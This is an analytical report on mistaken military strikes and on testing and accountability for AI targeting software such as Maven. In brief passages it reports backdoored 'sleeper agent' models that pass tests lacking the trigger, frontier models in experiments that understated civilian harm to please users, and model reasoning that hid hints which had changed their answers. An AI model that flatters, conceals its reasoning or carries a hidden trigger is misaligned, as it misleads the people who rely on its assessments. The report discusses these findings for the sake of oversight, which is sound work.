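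The explanation that the crew was overloaded comes mainly from Air Force and Army officials who spoke to Thom Shanker and Matt Richtel for *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (The New York Times, 2011). The officials thought that the reports of children had got lost among the radio calls and dozens of typed messages the crew had to handle while following the video. Overload is less convincing here than it would be for a message nobody read, because the crew read the reports of children and argued with them. They had been looking for weapons and fighters for hours, and the transcript suggests that they wanted to find them.

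A US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many more Afghans at the city's airport, and intelligence reports warned of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. The strike team followed such a car for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation and was running errands. The team saw him and his colleagues load containers that it thought might hold explosives.

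Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021 that he had found no violation of the law. He attributed the deaths to errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch. He added that the child was easy to miss for anyone not looking for one.

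He recommended that strike teams include people whose job is to question the prevailing interpretation. Eight more hours of the same video would probably not have helped, since the team was already interpreting each ordinary errand as another suspicious stop. Calling the aid organisation might have helped, although a call could also have warned a real bomber.

### Comparing the causes

| Attack | Check that existed | Evidence against attacking | Main cause |
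|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Aircraft codes, timetable, radio warnings | Steady climb and civilian code on the ship's own system | Expectation, with under four minutes to decide |
| Patriot shoot-downs, 2003 | Coded radio challenge and crew approval | For the Tornado, a flight path that would soon have changed | Wrong classification, with some opacity, and training to trust it |
| Uruzgan, 2010 | Second team watching the same video | Reports of children, and a convoy driving away | Expectation, made worse by overload |
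| Kabul, 2021 | Hours of video and several people watching | Ordinary errands, and a child in view before launch | Expectation |
| Minab, 2026 | Several reviews, with vetting uncertain | Analyst's note, satellite pictures and public website | Bad data, then expectation and haste |

The Patriot cases are the only ones in which opaque software clearly contributed to the mistake. The crew that shot down the Tornado saw a missile symbol and could not tell how loosely the software defined a missile. Engineers had written the criteria and could explain them, so the software was opaque in practice but not in principle. The other crews and reviewers could read everything on their screens.

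These cases are weaker evidence about AI than they may seem. None of the four older cases involved software that learned from data to choose a target, so a neural network's opacity could not have caused those mistakes. At Minab, the learned parts of Maven may have raised the school's priority for reasons nobody could trace, and the public would not know. The cases do show that making a system fully understandable would not prevent several well-known ways of attacking the wrong target.

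The investigations also show that having more time did not always prevent mistakes. The Patriot crew had a minute, the Kabul team had a working day and the Defense Intelligence Agency had years. People with longer to decide still made mistakes because they spent the time on evidence that fitted their first belief or did not look at the site again. More time helps if someone uses it to look for evidence that would rule the target out. In Uruzgan, someone looked for and found such evidence, but the crew dismissed it.

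Better software might have prevented some of these attacks. A program that compared pictures of Minab from 2013 and 2025 would probably have detected the new walls, and a desire for revenge or an expectation of ambush would not have affected its result. But someone would have had to assign it that comparison and supply a recent picture, and a reviewer would have had to be willing to act on the result.

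### The mistakes that nobody investigates

Inquiries into mistaken attacks do not usually examine the records of target nominations that reviewers rejected, so they cannot show how often review works.

An investigation that examines only mistaken attacks will find that review failed in every case, whatever share of errors the reviewers catch overall. Suppose two forces receive the same 10,000 nominations, of which 200 are wrong. In the first force, reviewers catch 190 of the errors (95 per cent), ten mistaken attacks follow, and investigators find ten failed reviews. In the second, reviewers catch only 100 (half), and investigators find 100 failed reviews.

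For the same reason, a condition that investigators find in every failure may also have been present in the successes. More than 1,000 targets were hurriedly prepared for the first day in Iran. All passed through a headquarters with one civilian-harm specialist, and many presumably had confident reviewers. Most may well have been correctly identified in the database. Haste and staff cuts can explain why nobody caught the mistake at Minab, but they don't distinguish the school from the other targets. To measure their effect, someone would have to compare mistaken attacks with a sample of sound ones.

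Press attention also seems to affect which failures receive an inquiry. Most of the dead at Minab were children, the building had a website, and reporters had satellite pictures of it within days. The military defended the Kabul strike until journalists reconstructed the driver's day. Cooper told Congress in May that he and his staff had spent a weekend reviewing 39 reported incidents in Iran and found that only Minab matched a US strike. He said the other 38 did not involve American munitions. He may be right, but a weekend left little time for each case, and any US strike they wrongly ruled out would never reach an investigator.

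Hindsight affects how investigators judge the cases that do get attention. An investigator who already knows that a building was a school will spot the playground in the picture immediately, and may underestimate how hard it was to notice for someone with a thousand sites to approve. Said's remark about the child in the Kabul video allows for this, but it can also be used to excuse the team, whose job included looking for children.

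The analyst's 2019 note is public only because the attack happened. Another analyst that winter may have compared two pictures of a former barracks, seen that it was now a clinic and had it taken off the target list, but without an attack there would be no inquiry to record it.

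## What testing can show about a system and its reviewers

An investigation begins after an attack has gone wrong, but testers can choose their cases in advance. They can include both correct and wrong nominations and count how many of each the software and its reviewers get right. What they learn depends on how much of the targeting process they include.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office publishes separate test frameworks for AI models, systems integration, the people who use the systems, and operational testing. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development, also covers these four areas. Operational testing normally means a realistic trial with typical users. For target-selection software, testers would also have to track how the system performs in the war itself.

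### Four levels of testing

A model test runs the software on pictures or records for which the testers already know the answers. It is easy to repeat, and can show that the software mistakes sheds for trucks, misses vehicles in snow or reports 87 per cent confidence when it is right only 60 per cent of the time. The 18th Airborne Corps has compared Maven with people in this way. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that as of 2024 Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. The human score provides a baseline for judging Maven's, but the comparison does not separate missed objects from false alarms. Analysts working with Maven might also do better or worse than either alone.

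The labels can also be wrong. Testers can park a truck in a field and know that it is a truck, but they can't set up a similar test for membership in an armed group. They have to take those labels from intelligence files, so a model that repeats a mistake in the files is scored as correct. Tests can also miss tampering. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of "sleeper agents", models that someone has altered to behave normally until a particular trigger appears. Such a model will pass if the trigger isn't among the test cases.

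A chain test follows known cases from the original source to the target folder. Testers could record in a copy of the databases that a barracks has become a clinic, then time how long the change takes to reach the targeting screen. At Minab, the analyst's 2019 note never reached that screen. A chain test can also reveal that two map entries come from one phone call, or that a "probable truck" became a "truck" along the way. The model test misses these faults because the testers feed clean data straight into the model. Testers without AI expertise could run an even simpler version by picking 200 database entries at random and comparing each with a recent picture.

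In a team test, real reviewers work with their usual screens, their usual number of nominations and a superior who wants results. The test can reveal automation bias, algorithm aversion, a backlog in legal review and checks that people skip when they are busy. It can also compare analysts alone, software alone and the two together. The Maven figures do not show how the three compare.

Monitoring during operations can catch changes that happen after the other tests are over, such as when the fighting moves, the enemy puts out decoys, or a commander lowers the score at which the software flags people. It is also the best chance of finding a failure that nobody thought to test for. However, the correct answers are hardest to get at this level.

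### Why the truth is scarce after a strike

An explosion destroys much of the evidence about what a building was for. A second blast may suggest that the building held rockets, but the absence of one does not prove that it held none. There may be no physical evidence of whether a dead man belonged to an armed group. The attackers often cannot visit the site, witnesses may be afraid to talk, and the group may conceal its losses.

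When analysts can't establish after a strike whether the man targeted was a militant, they may count him as one because the target folder described him that way. This makes the system's record look excellent without adding any evidence that it was right. Rejected nominations and missed targets get even less attention, so a force may never learn that its reviewers turned down sites that did store rockets.

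A force that cannot investigate every strike can still investigate a random sample thoroughly. If 5 of 50 sampled strikes hit the wrong target, the true error rate is probably between 3 and 22 per cent, which is imprecise but much better than no estimate. Investigators should also report the cases they could not resolve. If instead 5 of the 50 were wrong, 25 were right and 20 were unresolved, the error rate in the sample could be anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent. Leaving out the unresolved cases would give 17 per cent and hide most of the uncertainty. A similar sample of rejected nominations would show how often reviewers rejected valid targets.

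Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran campaign were correct. Elsewhere in the article they say this only of people outside the programme. The narrower claim is safer, since the Pentagon may hold records it has not released. Even so, the Pentagon would have needed some way to verify targets in a country that US forces could not search.

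### How rare targets lower precision

A classifier, meaning software that sorts cases into categories, can do well in a model test and still flag many of the wrong people. In a hypothetical population of 1,000,000, 30,000 are fighters. The classifier finds 90 per cent of the fighters, or 27,000. It wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the other 970,000 people, but that is 9,700 civilians. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is therefore:

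27,000 ÷ (27,000 + 9,700) = 74%

More than a quarter of the people it flags are civilians. In general, if *p* is the share of fighters in the population, *s* the share of fighters found and *f* the share of civilians wrongly flagged:

precision = *sp* ÷ (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The table keeps the same classifier and changes only the number of fighters.

| Fighters per 1,000,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Precision |
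|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 30,000 | 27,000 | 9,700 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

A unit that uses the software successfully in a district with many fighters could move it to a district with few and find that most of its flags are wrong, although the software has not changed. Test files can also make the software look more reliable than it would be in the second district. If developers test it on 1,000 fighters and 1,000 civilians, and it flags 900 of the fighters and 10 of the civilians, they can truthfully report a precision of 99 per cent.

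Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. With 30,000 fighters, the classifier puts 98.7 per cent of people in the right category, but a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 97 per cent.

Precision also depends on the threshold, the score at which the software flags a person. Suppose commanders want more names, so staff lower the threshold. The software now finds 95 per cent of the fighters but wrongly flags 3 per cent of the civilians. The list gains 1,500 fighters and 19,400 civilians, so only 7 per cent of the added names are fighters, and precision for the whole list falls to 49 per cent. Sampling the flagged names is the right way to measure precision, but the result holds only for the threshold and population sampled. Israeli staff reportedly used this method when they found that about 10 per cent of the names Lavender flagged were wrong.

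### How many cases a claim needs

A commander might reasonably want an error rate below 1 per cent, but a hundred test cases without a mistake would not establish it. If the true error rate is 1 per cent, the chance of getting *n* independent cases right in a row is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is 37 per cent for 100 cases and just below 5 per cent for 299. Testers therefore need about 300 error-free cases to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 1 per cent. This confidence level means that a system with an error rate of 1 per cent or more would pass the test less than one time in twenty.

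The number of error-free cases needed is roughly 3 divided by the claimed maximum error rate, so supporting a claim of less than 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. If one error occurs in the test for 1 per cent, the requirement rises from 299 cases to 473. A system with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent meets the 1 per cent standard but has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 cases without a mistake, so sensible testers plan for more cases and decide beforehand how many errors to allow.

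The test cases also have to be independent. Three hundred frames from one drone flight may show the same four trucks, and 300 phone records from one town may all reflect that town's market days. Even 300 properly chosen cases support claims only about similar places and targets. A delivery driver in another province may have habits that the test didn't include, and a test on trucks doesn't show how well the system identifies houses.

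An update also weakens the claim, because the 300 successes came from the old model and the new one may fail where the old one did well. Rerunning the old cases is quick and will catch some new faults. But if the developers used those cases to improve the model, it may have learned the answers, so testers need to withhold some cases from the developers.

If it takes two hours to establish the truth about each fresh case, 300 cases take 600 hours, nearly four days' work for the 20 reviewers in the earlier example. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires adoption of new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, within 30 days of release. A force could run a decent test within that deadline only if the cases, testers and computers were ready before the model arrived.

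### Measuring whether reviewers catch mistakes

A force needs to know the truth about only some targets to test its reviewers. It can plant errors among the nominations they check, much as airport security staff insert images of guns into X-ray pictures of real bags. One nomination might give the coordinates of a bakery that the testers photographed last week, and another might attribute a phone to the wrong brother.

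Suppose testers plant 100 errors among a month's 10,000 nominations and reviewers reject 70 of them. The reviewers' catch rate is about 70 per cent, though it could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 79 per cent. If they also rejected 140 real nominations that investigators later confirmed were wrong, the month probably contained 140 ÷ 0.7 = 200 real errors, of which 60 got through. This assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If reviewers catch only half of the real errors, there were 280 and 140 got through. The planted errors therefore need to resemble past mistakes, such as nominating a school on former military land. Testers also need to include nominations known to be correct, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

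Blind second reviews can estimate how many errors reviewers miss without planting any. A second reviewer examines a random sample of nominations without seeing the first reviewer's decision or the software's score, and investigators look into any case that either reviewer rejected. Suppose reviewer A found 40 confirmed errors and reviewer B found 30, including 24 that A also found. A caught 80 per cent of B's errors, so A's 40 are probably about 80 per cent of all the errors in the sample, for a total of about 50. Together they found 46, so both probably missed about 4.

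The estimate is unreliable if the same evidence misled both reviewers, as a shared database entry could have done at Minab. The second review is better if, for at least part of the sample, the reviewer has a source the first one didn't, such as a new satellite image.

Testers can find out how many nominations a reviewer can handle by varying the workload at random. In an eight-hour shift, 24 nominations leave 20 minutes for each, 96 leave 5 minutes and 240 leave 2. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of seeded errors at 24 nominations, 85 per cent at 96 and 45 per cent at 240, the force has good grounds for a limit near 100. It should also vary how often errors occur, because people may stop looking when nearly everything is correct, and compare catch rates in the first and seventh hours.

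If testers plant false nominations in live work, somebody might attack a harmless site, such as a bakery, a risk that airport screening tests don't carry. Testers would have to keep a separate list of planted cases and remove each one before it reached a commander, with a software block in case they forgot. Both safeguards can fail, for example if an analyst copies a planted nomination into an ally's system. Fusion software may also store the nomination and later count it as earlier suspicion of the bakery.

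The reviewers' behaviour may change too. An analyst who knows about the seeds might dismiss a real threat as a test, or approve a doubtful nomination, assuming that someone will remove it if it is false. Seeds also use up review time. At two hours each, 100 of them take 200 hours, which during a busy period leaves less time to check real targets. If superiors use the results to punish reviewers, the reviewers will learn to reject anything that looks like a seed.

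Most of this testing could use a copy of last week's nominations, with errors added, in a room with no connection to any weapon. Reviewers would know that nothing depended on the result, so they might check less carefully than usual, or more carefully because someone was watching. Planting a few errors among live nominations would help measure that difference. This is much easier to justify in deliberate targeting, where there are days to remove the errors, than in dynamic targeting, where there are only minutes.

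### Qualifying operators and certifying units

Tests matter only if somebody acts on the results. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes that commanders define when and where a system may be used, that operators qualify on it, that units renew their certification regularly, and that each unit have a responsible-AI officer.

Statistically, a test in one setting supports use only in similar settings, so a system's approved use needs a defined scope. Probasco and colleagues compare this scope to rules of engagement, which commanders already tighten or loosen as conditions change. They also want every deployment to be reversible. But software like Maven keeps acquiring new uses. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) lists logistics, force readiness and budget data among the recent ones. A useful approval would therefore cover a particular function,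 such as finding armoured vehicles in daylight pictures of open country, because a single approval for all of Maven would mean very little.

Probasco and colleagues suggest that operators study in a classroom, practise and, where lives are at stake, take a rigorous examination. They cite a training programme at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as an early example. In the West Point experiment, people's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, so a written exam on neural networks may be a poor way to screen operators. An exam with 50 target folders, some of them wrong, would directly test whether they can spot errors.

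Certifying the whole unit is the strongest of these proposals because it can take account of staffing and pace. Even a well-qualified analyst is a poor safeguard with 20 seconds per name. A certificate could therefore limit the number of nominations per shift, and lapse when the unit moves, loses staff or receives a new model. Probasco and her co-authors want units to log the system's performance and share it with data scientists and evaluators, but they leave the operator's qualification to the unit's commander. An outside examiner would be more convincing, because a commander who wants more targets by morning has a reason to be lenient.

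Like the safety officers that military units already have, the responsible-AI officer would teach colleagues about the system, pass on news of faults and report incidents to a higher authority. This would cost little, and someone close to the work may notice a problem long before headquarters does. But neither version of the proposal lists the power to suspend a system among the officer's duties, so a practice may continue even after the officer has reported it accurately.

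To ensure accountability, Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend in their memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that a person carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. The aim is sound, but they set no limit on reviewers' workload. If a force had 1,000 nominations a day and each took two hours to check at each of three stages, the reviews would take 6,000 hours a day. Unless the force also limits nominations, reviewers are likely to sign off on targets without checking them carefully.

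Their research proposals are more practical and include stress-testing systems on simulated "military ranges", in situations that include time pressure and a danger of escalation. The tests would look for faults such as preferring easy targets because they are quick to confirm, or understating civilian harm because users want to hear that a strike is acceptable. Researchers have seen such behaviour in experiments with frontier models, but this does not establish that it occurs in fielded targeting software. Testers can easily check for it by submitting the same target folder twice, once with a commander who is eager to strike and once with a reluctant one, and seeing whether the harm estimate changes.

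The purchasing standards might require suppliers to provide faithful, readable records of a model's reasoning. No supplier can honestly promise this, given that models' written reasoning in the 2025 experiments usually omitted a hint that had changed their answer. A contract could already enforce the memo's companion proposal, that suppliers declare what they cannot explain.

### The people available to do the testing

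In the United States, the number of people who could carry out such tests independently has fallen sharply. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after failures in weapons such as the M16 rifle, to get independent judgements of whether equipment works in combat. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. He said this would save $300 million a year and remove redundant functions that slowed weapons deliveries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025).

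The Pentagon's weapons-testing office went from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, while the number of weapon programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173. These figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, and are cited in a letter of protest released by Senator Warren's office (2026). The cuts left nearly 6 programmes for each post, up from about 2. The testing office also lost its contracted analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reported that their work had come to a halt.

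In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the remaining staff say they took on more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the contract stopped. Staff who have lost colleagues are not neutral, and GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but its overall judgement was that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. According to the letter, the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026.

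Most of the office's work concerned conventional weapons, so it is uncertain how much testing of target-selection software the cuts prevented. The Pentagon's AI office, whose work is closer to the subject, is also short of staff. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports on a second GAO review, published in October. The division for responsible AI had filled 3 of its 10 posts as of February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

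The auditors also surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. Officials for three projects did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten of more than 300 projects are too few to give a reliable percentage, and some were at an early stage. But without a plan for monitoring, officials have no way to notice drift, even if the model did well in the laboratory.

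Kane and Chaudhry think that no part of the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale required. They say the department relies on tests run by the companies selling the software and is short of engineers, computers and usable data. Pentagon computing facilities can wait 6 to 18 months for accreditation, and longer if the work is classified. Congress had authorised a testing sandbox, a cross-departmental evaluation team and a governance subcommittee, but by August 2026 the deadlines for all three had passed and none existed.

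Chaudhry might be expected to want more testing because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, but the October audit supports the point about staff. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says the Pentagon may also lack the data to monitor software that companies own. If so, hiring more testers would not be enough, and the contracts would have to give them access to that data.

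### Fielding quickly and learning in use

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, argues from Maven's history that software improves when engineers work beside the people who use it. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), he told Congress that the older approach kept soldiers at a distance from development and often delivered equipment that was already obsolete. He counts the ability to test and refine systems in live environments among the department's main advantages. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* similarly argues for deploying AI tools to command centres during real operations, so that users gain experience and engineers hear what goes wrong.

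The argument for learning from a system in use has considerable merit. A laboratory cannot reproduce a commander's impatience or an enemy's newest decoy. Waiting also does harm, because the existing process makes mistakes. An outdated database, for example, led to the Minab strike. The 18th Airborne Corps' work with Maven's engineers is an example of learning in use.

But people learn from use only if they find out when they were wrong. A unit using software to find missile launchers may find out within the hour, while one looking for members of an armed group may never find out. Even if it does, the mistake may already have killed a family. Stanley credits Maven and a related data platform with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran, and says the question is no longer whether the approach works. But his own figures cover speed, users and volume, not how many targets were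 correctly identified.

Some advocates of faster adoption want to keep testing. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study and wants the Pentagon to accept more industrial and operational risk. But he argues for modernising testing instead of eliminating it, partly because gutting it could discourage people from adopting the technology. Kane and Chaudhry would save time on security accreditation, which establishes whether software endangers the network it runs on and can take 12 to 18 months. They would replace much of that wait with provisional approval and continuous monitoring, but would not relax the separate test of whether the system does what its supplier claims.

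A force can also gain experience with new software before anyone's life depends on the output. It can run the software alongside the existing process for a month, keep its nominations out of the target list, and have investigators check a sample. A commander in the middle of a war who won't leave a promising list unused for that long could start with nominations that a drone pass can confirm, such as launchers and tanks, and hold back the names of people.

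## Who answers for a wrong target: law, records and oversight

The law of war requires people to check targets. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military one. They must also take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. The law has no rule on how long a force must test targeting software before using it.

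More than 170 states have joined the treaty, including Britain, Germany, Russia, Ukraine and China. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. Customary law, the practices that states follow because they consider them legally required, also binds those three. The International Committee of the Red Cross concluded in its 2005 study that customary law includes the duty to verify targets. The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Since 2023 the Pentagon's Law of War Manual has also required commanders to presume that a person or building is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The manual sets no percentage, so it does not settle whether a score of 87 is enough to overcome that presumption.

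When Britain ratified the treaty, it defined "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Several other states use nearly the same words. Article 57 therefore imposes a duty of effort. A commander who checks nothing breaches it even if the building turns out to be full of rockets, and mistakenly hitting a bakery is not a breach if the commander made every practicable check.

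### When the commander chose the pace

At the cold-storage warehouse, further checks were not feasible because the trucks were about to leave. Suppose instead that the trucks are staying, but the analyst has only 9.6 minutes because headquarters has sent 1,000 nominations to 20 reviewers. She still can't make the checks, but now the cause is the workload headquarters set.

If lawyers judge feasibility only by the analyst's situation, then she did what she could and nobody broke the rule. That reading would let a force escape the duty by overloading its reviewers. The wording of Article 57 supports a wider reading, because it covers people who plan attacks as well as those who decide on them, and whoever set the number of nominations was planning attacks. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign took a similar view in 2000,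 writing that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence about targets. That duty begins long before the analyst receives any particular folder.

Speed can be a military necessity, and the definition of "feasible" allows for military considerations. An opening attack gains much from surprise, and a launcher that survives the first hour may fire in the second. But these reasons apply to some targets more than others. At two hours per check, 20 reviewers need 12.5 days to check 1,000 nominations. On the first day, headquarters could attack the launchers and the sites it has already verified, and leave the other buildings until someone has checked them. The enemy might empty a few of them in the meantime. A commander who finds that unacceptable should be able to give a reason for each kind of target, other than the number of nominations.

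Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that non-governmental organisations have raised the same concern about feasible precautions. It cites a count by Airwars that US and Israeli forces struck 17,000 targets in Iran over 40 days, an average of 425 a day. The count alone does not prove a breach, since planners may have verified many of those targets in peacetime.

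Staffing is harder to judge. The law does not require a poor army to buy drones, and it probably doesn't require a rich army to keep a civilian-harm team of any particular size. But US Central Command reportedly cut its team from ten people to one before the Minab strike, and a force that has just made such a cut can hardly argue that the checks it used to make were impracticable. Domestic law can set a firmer minimum. In 2018 Congress ordered the Pentagon to create a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the Trump administration has tried to close the center but needs Congress to change the law first.

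### Whether targeting software needs a weapons review

Under Article 36 of the same treaty, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty but has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

Lawyers disagree over whether Article 36 covers decision-support systems. Those who say it does not point out that the software damages nothing, and that states have never reviewed satellites or filing cabinets as weapons, though both help to find targets. Those who say it does argue that a program that scores a whole population and determines whose name reaches an analyst has changed how the force fights, so it is at least part of a method of warfare. Since it would be odd to review a missile's fuse but not the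 software that proposed the target, the second view seems stronger for Lavender than for a program that tidies up reports.

A review might achieve little if it followed the usual pattern, even if everyone agreed it was necessary. Reviewers generally assess a weapon only once, and they look at what it does when used as intended. The hypothetical classifier in the testing example had a precision of 91 per cent in a district with many fighters and 8 per cent in one with few. A lawyer cannot say whether using it would be lawful without knowing the district, the threshold and how long a person will spend on each name. The answer could also change with the next update. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* reports that a bill by Senator Adam Schiff, the Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act, would require a new review whenever the AI in a covered weapon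 changes significantly. The bill covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so software that only nominates targets might not be covered.

### Following one wrong nomination

Suppose the warehouse did hold fish, and a missile hit it at night and killed eleven workers. Investigators then work back through the folder.

An intelligence agency's database still listed the previous tenant, a haulage firm with links to the armed group. An agency official had received the new business register a year earlier and never loaded it. The company that trained the phone-scoring model knew that the model confused couriers with delivery drivers, and disclosed this on page 60 of a technical manual. The analyst looked at the trucks for a few minutes and approved the nomination. The legal adviser asked how many people were likely to be inside, but did not ask what evidence supported the identification. The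 commander who approved the strike had doubled the number of nominations per shift a week before, although her staff had warned her that reviewers were already skipping checks.

None of them wanted to kill warehouse workers, which matters for criminal guilt. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States, Israel and Iran have not joined, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, so an honest mistake about what a building is will usually rule it out. The Yugoslavia tribunal also accepted recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk. A commander can also be guilty if she knew or should have known of her subordinates' crimes and did nothing, but here no subordinate committed a crime.

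The commander in this example comes closest to having committed a crime, because she ignored a warning. But the warning was about nominations in general, and the case against her would be much stronger if someone had told her that this building had a new tenant. Just Security notes reports, which the Pentagon has not confirmed, that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike. If the reports are true, it matters a great deal whether the warnings were about the whole database or about the school.

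In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA mistook the building for an arms agency and proposed it as a target. The databases meant to catch such mistakes still listed the embassy at its old address. The bombing killed three people. The committee that reviewed the campaign for the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal thought that the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target. It also advised against trying to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six other employees. The United States paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families, and $28 million for the building.

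Administrative discipline, such as a reprimand or removal from a post, requires no proof of criminal intent. US military law also makes careless neglect of duty an offence. The US military disciplined 16 people after the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz, without charging any of them with a crime, and disciplined nobody after the 2021 Kabul drone strike. In the warehouse case, the analyst is the easiest person to punish because her name is on the approval, although she had the least power over her working conditions. The official who never loaded the register might receive a written reprimand. The commander's decision to double the pace may look like ordinary management unless investigators also ask who set it.

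Developers are well protected, at least in the United States. Relatives of people who died on Iran Air flight 655 sued the US government and companies that had helped build the Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because the law does not allow such suits over wartime combat activities. A government can still penalise a supplier under its contract. In the warehouse case, the company had disclosed the fault, so it would have a decent defence. Palantir's position after Minab was that maintaining the data was not its job. Whether that is right also depends partly on contracts the public has not seen.

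A state can be held responsible without anyone finding a guilty person. Under a rule that goes back to the Hague Convention of 1907, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and owes compensation if they break the laws of war. International law also treats the intelligence agency and the headquarters as parts of one state, so the official's unloaded register and the commander's doubled workload count together. It was clearly feasible for the state to consult a register it already had. This responsibility is hard to enforce, because families can rarely sue a foreign government over a military attack. The United States paid $61.8 million to the relatives of Iranians killed on flight 655, but only after almost eight years and a case at the International Court of Justice, and it admitted no liability in the settlement.

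### Does opacity leave nobody to blame?

People deserve blame only for what they could have foreseen and prevented. If nobody can tell how a network reaches its scores, the argument goes, nobody could have foreseen a particular wrong score, so an attack based on that score may have victims but nobody who deserves punishment.

The usual reply is that somebody chose to field the system and somebody else decided how fast to use it. Just Security takes this position on the law, under which commanders, states and sometimes individuals remain responsible whether or not they used AI. The reply is convincing where the risk was known. If tests show that 5 per cent of 1,000 daily nominations are wrong and that reviewers catch half of those errors, the commander should expect to approve 25 wrong targets a day. She cannot tell which 25 are wrong, and no explanation of the network's output would let her,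 but she can reduce the number of nominations or demand an independent check. The errors were therefore foreseeable in the sense that matters for responsibility.

Her defence is also no better if she skipped the tests, because she cannot claim that a failure surprised her if she never checked for it.

If an enemy secretly altered a model in a way that no reasonable test would reveal, the people who used it may have done nothing wrong, and the saboteur is to blame. There may also be pure accidents, as there are with aircraft and medicines, for which a state can compensate people without punishing anyone. Criminal law does leave a gap, since a commander who expects 25 wrong approvals does not thereby intend to attack civilians. But the model's opacity does not create that gap, because she could be in the same position with a one-page scoring rule or a card index.

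Opacity makes responsibility harder to prove. An inquiry has to establish whether the data, the model or the reviewer failed, and what each person could see at the time. After the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq, the US military said it could not tell whether AI had played a part, which an inquiry would need to know before dividing blame between the software and its users.

Having a person approve each target can make matters worse. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a human in the loop may give a reassuring appearance of control while having no real effect on the decision. That person is also the obvious one to blame if something goes wrong. CNN reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions". That statement would be true even if an analyst had only 20 seconds to review each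 name. CNN also reported that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but places no explicit limits on where in the process they can use AI.

### Records that would settle what happened

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an article for the US National Defense University, proposes compulsory human checkpoints and decision logs that an auditor can examine. Several bills in Congress also call for records, but according to Just Security, they offer little guidance on what a force must keep to reconstruct a decision. The table lists what each measure would need.

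| Measure | What someone has to record | What secrecy may keep from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Log of inputs and versions | Each item the system used, the model version, the threshold and the exact output | Sources and thresholds |
| Dates on source data | When someone last observed the site, separately from the last edit | Collection dates that would expose a source |
| Named approver | Name, time, reasons, and any evidence from outside the system | Names |
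| Limit on nominations per reviewer | Nominations received, minutes spent, rejections, and who lifted the limit | Staffing and pace during the war |
| Minimum checks for risky targets | Which checks took place, the origin of each source, and who waived a check | Informants' identities |
| Outside audit | Findings on a random sample of approved and rejected nominations | Individual folders |
| Published investigation | The cause, the age of the data, the software's part and the checks that staff skipped | Sources and some capabilities |

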